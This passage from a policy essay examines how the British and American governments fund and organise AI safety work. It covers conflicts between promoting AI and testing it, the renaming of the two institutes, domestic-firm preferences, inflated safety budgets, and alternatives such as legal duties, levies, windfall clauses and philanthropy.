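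Britain's institute is a directorate of DSIT, the ministry that promotes AI. The UK government announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same press release. The institute tests Anthropic's models. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced that a new government-backed biosecurity laboratory would receive up to £200 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties give the government more to lose by offending the companies, though they don't show that the institute has softened a finding. Parliament can't easily check whether it has. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for confirmation.

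The case for leaving safety with the bodies that promote AI is that they have money and know the industry. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's ability to test leading models before release "really, really unique", an advantage shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Companies might be slower to give that access to an agency with which they had no other business. Some people similarly hope that the American centre's link with the White House will bring it attention and funding, but it has not brought much yet. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has no permanent leader.

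Being close to an agency that promotes AI can give testers access to models, but it doesn't protect their right to publish. A government could address this by letting an independent board decide what to release, without moving the testers.

### New names and new priorities

Safety research often takes years, and a government that values it mainly as a way to promote AI may change its mind about which risks matter before the work is finished. Researchers are then left without a government body responsible for their subject. In 2025 both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

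| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Dropped | Work on bias and freedom of speech | References to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" in partner scientists' objectives, shortly before the new name |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office | Assessing rivals' AI and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |
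| Kept | Testing for dangerous abilities, and research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers, and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks |

The British change was smaller than the new name suggests. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, promised that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair said that it had focused on security from the start, which was only partly true. The original plan gave societal harms, including biased outputs and discrimination, the same prominence as misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control. Meyer (2025) also describes these harms as part of the institute's earlier focus. In his letter to Parliament, Kyle moved responsibility for bias to other UK government schemes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

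The institute continued other work on society and has since published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject from its original plan. It also expanded its research on loss of control. Kyle's letter warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute opened the Alignment Project five months later. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that a minister still listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects in October 2025. AI Now (2025), a research group that often criticises the industry, was more worried about the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's scientists, because AI brings its own security weaknesses into military systems.

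The institute was already supporting AI adoption before it was renamed. DSIT argued in 2023 that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption".

In the United States the change of purpose was more explicit. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the renamed centre as industry's main point of contact with the government and directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That phrase fits a model that helps someone write a computer virus, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, which researchers hope to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it. Biometric Update reports that in March NIST had already told the institute's partner scientists to remove the words in the table from their objectives.

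Carvao (2025) saw the centre's new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, expected its core mission to continue. The evidence in 2025 favoured MacKenzie, since the centre stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements with developers. Events in 2026 fit Carvao's view better, because the centre stopped publishing reports and the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Testing continues. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes a new White House framework for measuring hacking ability, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it more than a month later.

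Bias had not become less common when both countries shifted their focus away from it. NEDO dropped its safety theme after a single contest, a more drastic change than either renaming. Governments may have good reasons to change priorities as AI changes, and any public funder would face some of these problems.

### Large and domestic firms

Governments that promote AI usually want their own companies to benefit, and this can exclude whoever is best at safety. Foreign laboratories could not enter NEDO's safety theme, even with a better guardrail. The long wait for payment also favoured companies with cash, such as the two NTT companies that received 60% of the safety money.

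Owning stakes in AI companies also gives the state a financial interest in favourable test results. HM Treasury announced another £60 million for a Sovereign AI Fund that invests directly in British AI companies. If state testers find a serious fault in one of those companies' models, the value of the state's investment may fall.

Supporters answer that foreign companies may neglect local languages. This is a safety problem because a guardrail that works in English can miss abuse in another language. The argument is less persuasive for Japanese, which several foreign guardrails already handle, than for languages with fewer paying customers. Supporters also point to resilience. Narayan argued that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", and a foreign supplier can withdraw a model or change it without warning. A third benefit is skills, since engineers who have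 trained a model know more about how models can fail.

These are good reasons to support a domestic industry, but they don't justify keeping foreigners out of safety research. Japan can use a theorem or an open-source test from Canada as easily as one from Osaka. The Alignment Project accepted applicants from any country, and Britain will still be able to use what they discover. A national model built for resilience also still needs outside testing, because if hospitals and ministries all depend on it, a fault could affect all of them at once.

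### What counts as safety

A government can make its safety budget look larger by including things it would have bought anyway. Only 29% of the money that HM Treasury announced under the heading "AI Security" in October 2026 is for the AI Security Institute. The rest includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies, and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures against dangerous pathogens, which a country would need even without AI. All of this may be money well spent, and AI could make biological and cyber attacks more likely. But someone who read only the heading would think Britain was spending more than three times as much on studying AI's own risks as it is.

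Prizes can create the same confusion by paying companies to fix faults, such as invented answers, that their customers would complain about anyway.

One objection to classing chatbot faults as product quality problems is that they are hurting people today, while the worst risks from AI remain uncertain. DSIT had already found examples in 2023 of chatbots encouraging harmful actions and giving biased advice. Invented medical advice can harm a patient who follows it, however officials classify the fault.

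But the reply shows only that someone should fix these faults, which may be the vendor's job. The case for public money is stronger when the customer doesn't suffer from the fault. An employer may never notice that its recruitment software rejects good candidates from one ethnic group, and the rejected candidates didn't choose the software. By this test, bias deserves public money more than most hallucinations in office software do, yet both renamed institutes moved away from work on bias. Budgets would be easier to judge if governments published separate totals for product reliability, alignment and security against attack, and showed how much of each went to vendors.

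### Other ways to pay for safety

A separate safety funder would address the conflict of roles most directly. It would have no adoption target, and its staff could publish an unwelcome result without embarrassing their own minister. The split of the Atomic Energy Commission shows that a government can separate the two roles and still promote the technology. Canada has partly separated them by letting CIFAR choose projects, although CIFAR also runs a scheme to recruit AI researchers. The drawbacks would be weaker links with developers and perhaps a smaller budget, since a fund that promises no growth has less support in a finance ministry. A funder that only awards grants could work without those links, but testing unreleased models requires them. A government might therefore move the grants to a new body and leave the testers where they are.

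Legal duties could change the race itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when e and μ both equal 1 and neither team knows anyone's capability, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 50% chance of success, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If a law required a safety level of 0.9, each team's chance of winning would stay the same, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.45. Neither team would choose that level alone, because it would then be less likely to win. Legal duties would also make developers bear more of the cost of their own safety, instead of waiting for a grant.

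This only works if the law covers all the serious competitors and inspectors can measure what it requires. Inspection is expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,900 staff and a budget of $879 million in 2021, almost 90 times what the American AI centre receives. Neither government has gone far in this direction. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in April 2026 Narayan repeated the British view that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. By August, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems several times, Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing before release. In September President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the White House has not explained how it will monitor them.

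Legal duties also produce little basic research, because a company that has to pass a test will look for the cheapest way to pass it. A levy could pay for the research instead. A charge of 0.1% on £27 billion of AI sales would raise £27 million a year, as much as the Alignment Project's entire funding. The income would grow with the industry, and taxpayers who never use AI would not have to contribute. Companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, and a country acting alone might drive some business abroad. A levy on sales would also give the safety funder a reason to want more sales, a mild form of the conflict it was supposed to avoid. Collecting a fixed annual total from the largest developers would remove that incentive.

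A related idea is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share any extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses it with the same race model. The promise makes losing less painful, which in the model means lower enmity (e). If the clause made a rival's success worth a quarter as much to a company as its own, e would fall from 1 to 0.75, and the risk in the two-team example would fall from 50% to 33%. But the companies would pay nothing until one of them had made the profits, so the clause can't fund the research needed before then.

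Private philanthropy avoids ministries altogether. A foundation can back an unfashionable idea for ten years, pay people in any country and decide within weeks. It can also support work that governments are unlikely to commission, such as criticism of their own AI programmes. But a handful of donors decide which risks matter, and voters can't remove them. Some donors made their money from AI, and any of them can lose interest. Philanthropic funding was also modest when the Alignment Project opened. A foundation can't make a company hand over an unreleased model for testing, so philanthropy is best suited to work that doesn't need that access, such as alignment theory and experiments on open models.
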